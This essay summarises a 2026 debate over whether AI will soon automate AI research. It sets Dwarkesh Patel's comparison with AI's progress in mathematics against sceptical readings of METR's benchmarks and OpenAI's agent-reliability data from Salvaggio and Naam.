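Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away and possibly only months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, because automated research would compress so much progress into a single year.

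Patel cites METR's figure showing that the pace of progress has doubled, the 26 percent of work that Claude leads, and the rise in daily spending on agents by OpenAI's heaviest users from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 over the summer. Only METR's figure measures the speed of progress. The other two show that companies are giving AI more work.

Patel mainly argues by comparison with mathematics, where AI needed only 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem. Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without being able to do either. He adds that this weakness matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want theories that deepen their understanding, whereas an AI company mainly wants a method that makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody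 can explain why it works.

Patel gives the example of the Transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas says people could have invented two years earlier. Researchers had already found that its central mechanism, attention, helped with long texts and parallel training. Patel thinks current AI is especially good at this kind of discovery, which takes persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring ideas. If he is right, many useful combinations of existing ideas may still be untried. But the comparison with mathematics is weakest on checking results, because a computer can verify a proof with little computation, whereas testing a new training method may take a large experiment.

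### The sceptical reading

Salvaggio objects that the benchmarks behind METR's estimate favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, which developers also train models on. Progress on these tasks may not carry over to choosing research questions. He also points out that METR published its assessment shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. He says Anthropic commissioned the assessment, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies let it use their models for free.

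Naam draws on OpenAI's data instead. Over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on only 86 percent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks on which they succeeded 80 percent of the time took people about 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, the corresponding figure for Claude Mythos Preview was three hours, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb implies about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those times are 12 to 16 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data, a large enough gap to matter even though the tasks differ.

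Reliability on short tasks matters because research involves many of them in sequence. If an agent succeeds 86 percent of the time at each step and cannot recover from mistakes, it completes ten steps in a row only 22 percent of the time. Agents that notice and correct their errors would do better, but the agents in the unpublished-paper test were bad at this.

In a November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds that the 80 percent horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's benchmark implied. This is compatible with the rapid gains in OpenAI's own table, because agents can become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. Occasional success on long tasks is useful to a researcher who can run many attempts and discard the failures, which helps explain how AI could double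 the pace of research while people still direct it. For research to proceed without people, agents would have to become reliable enough to discard the failures themselves.
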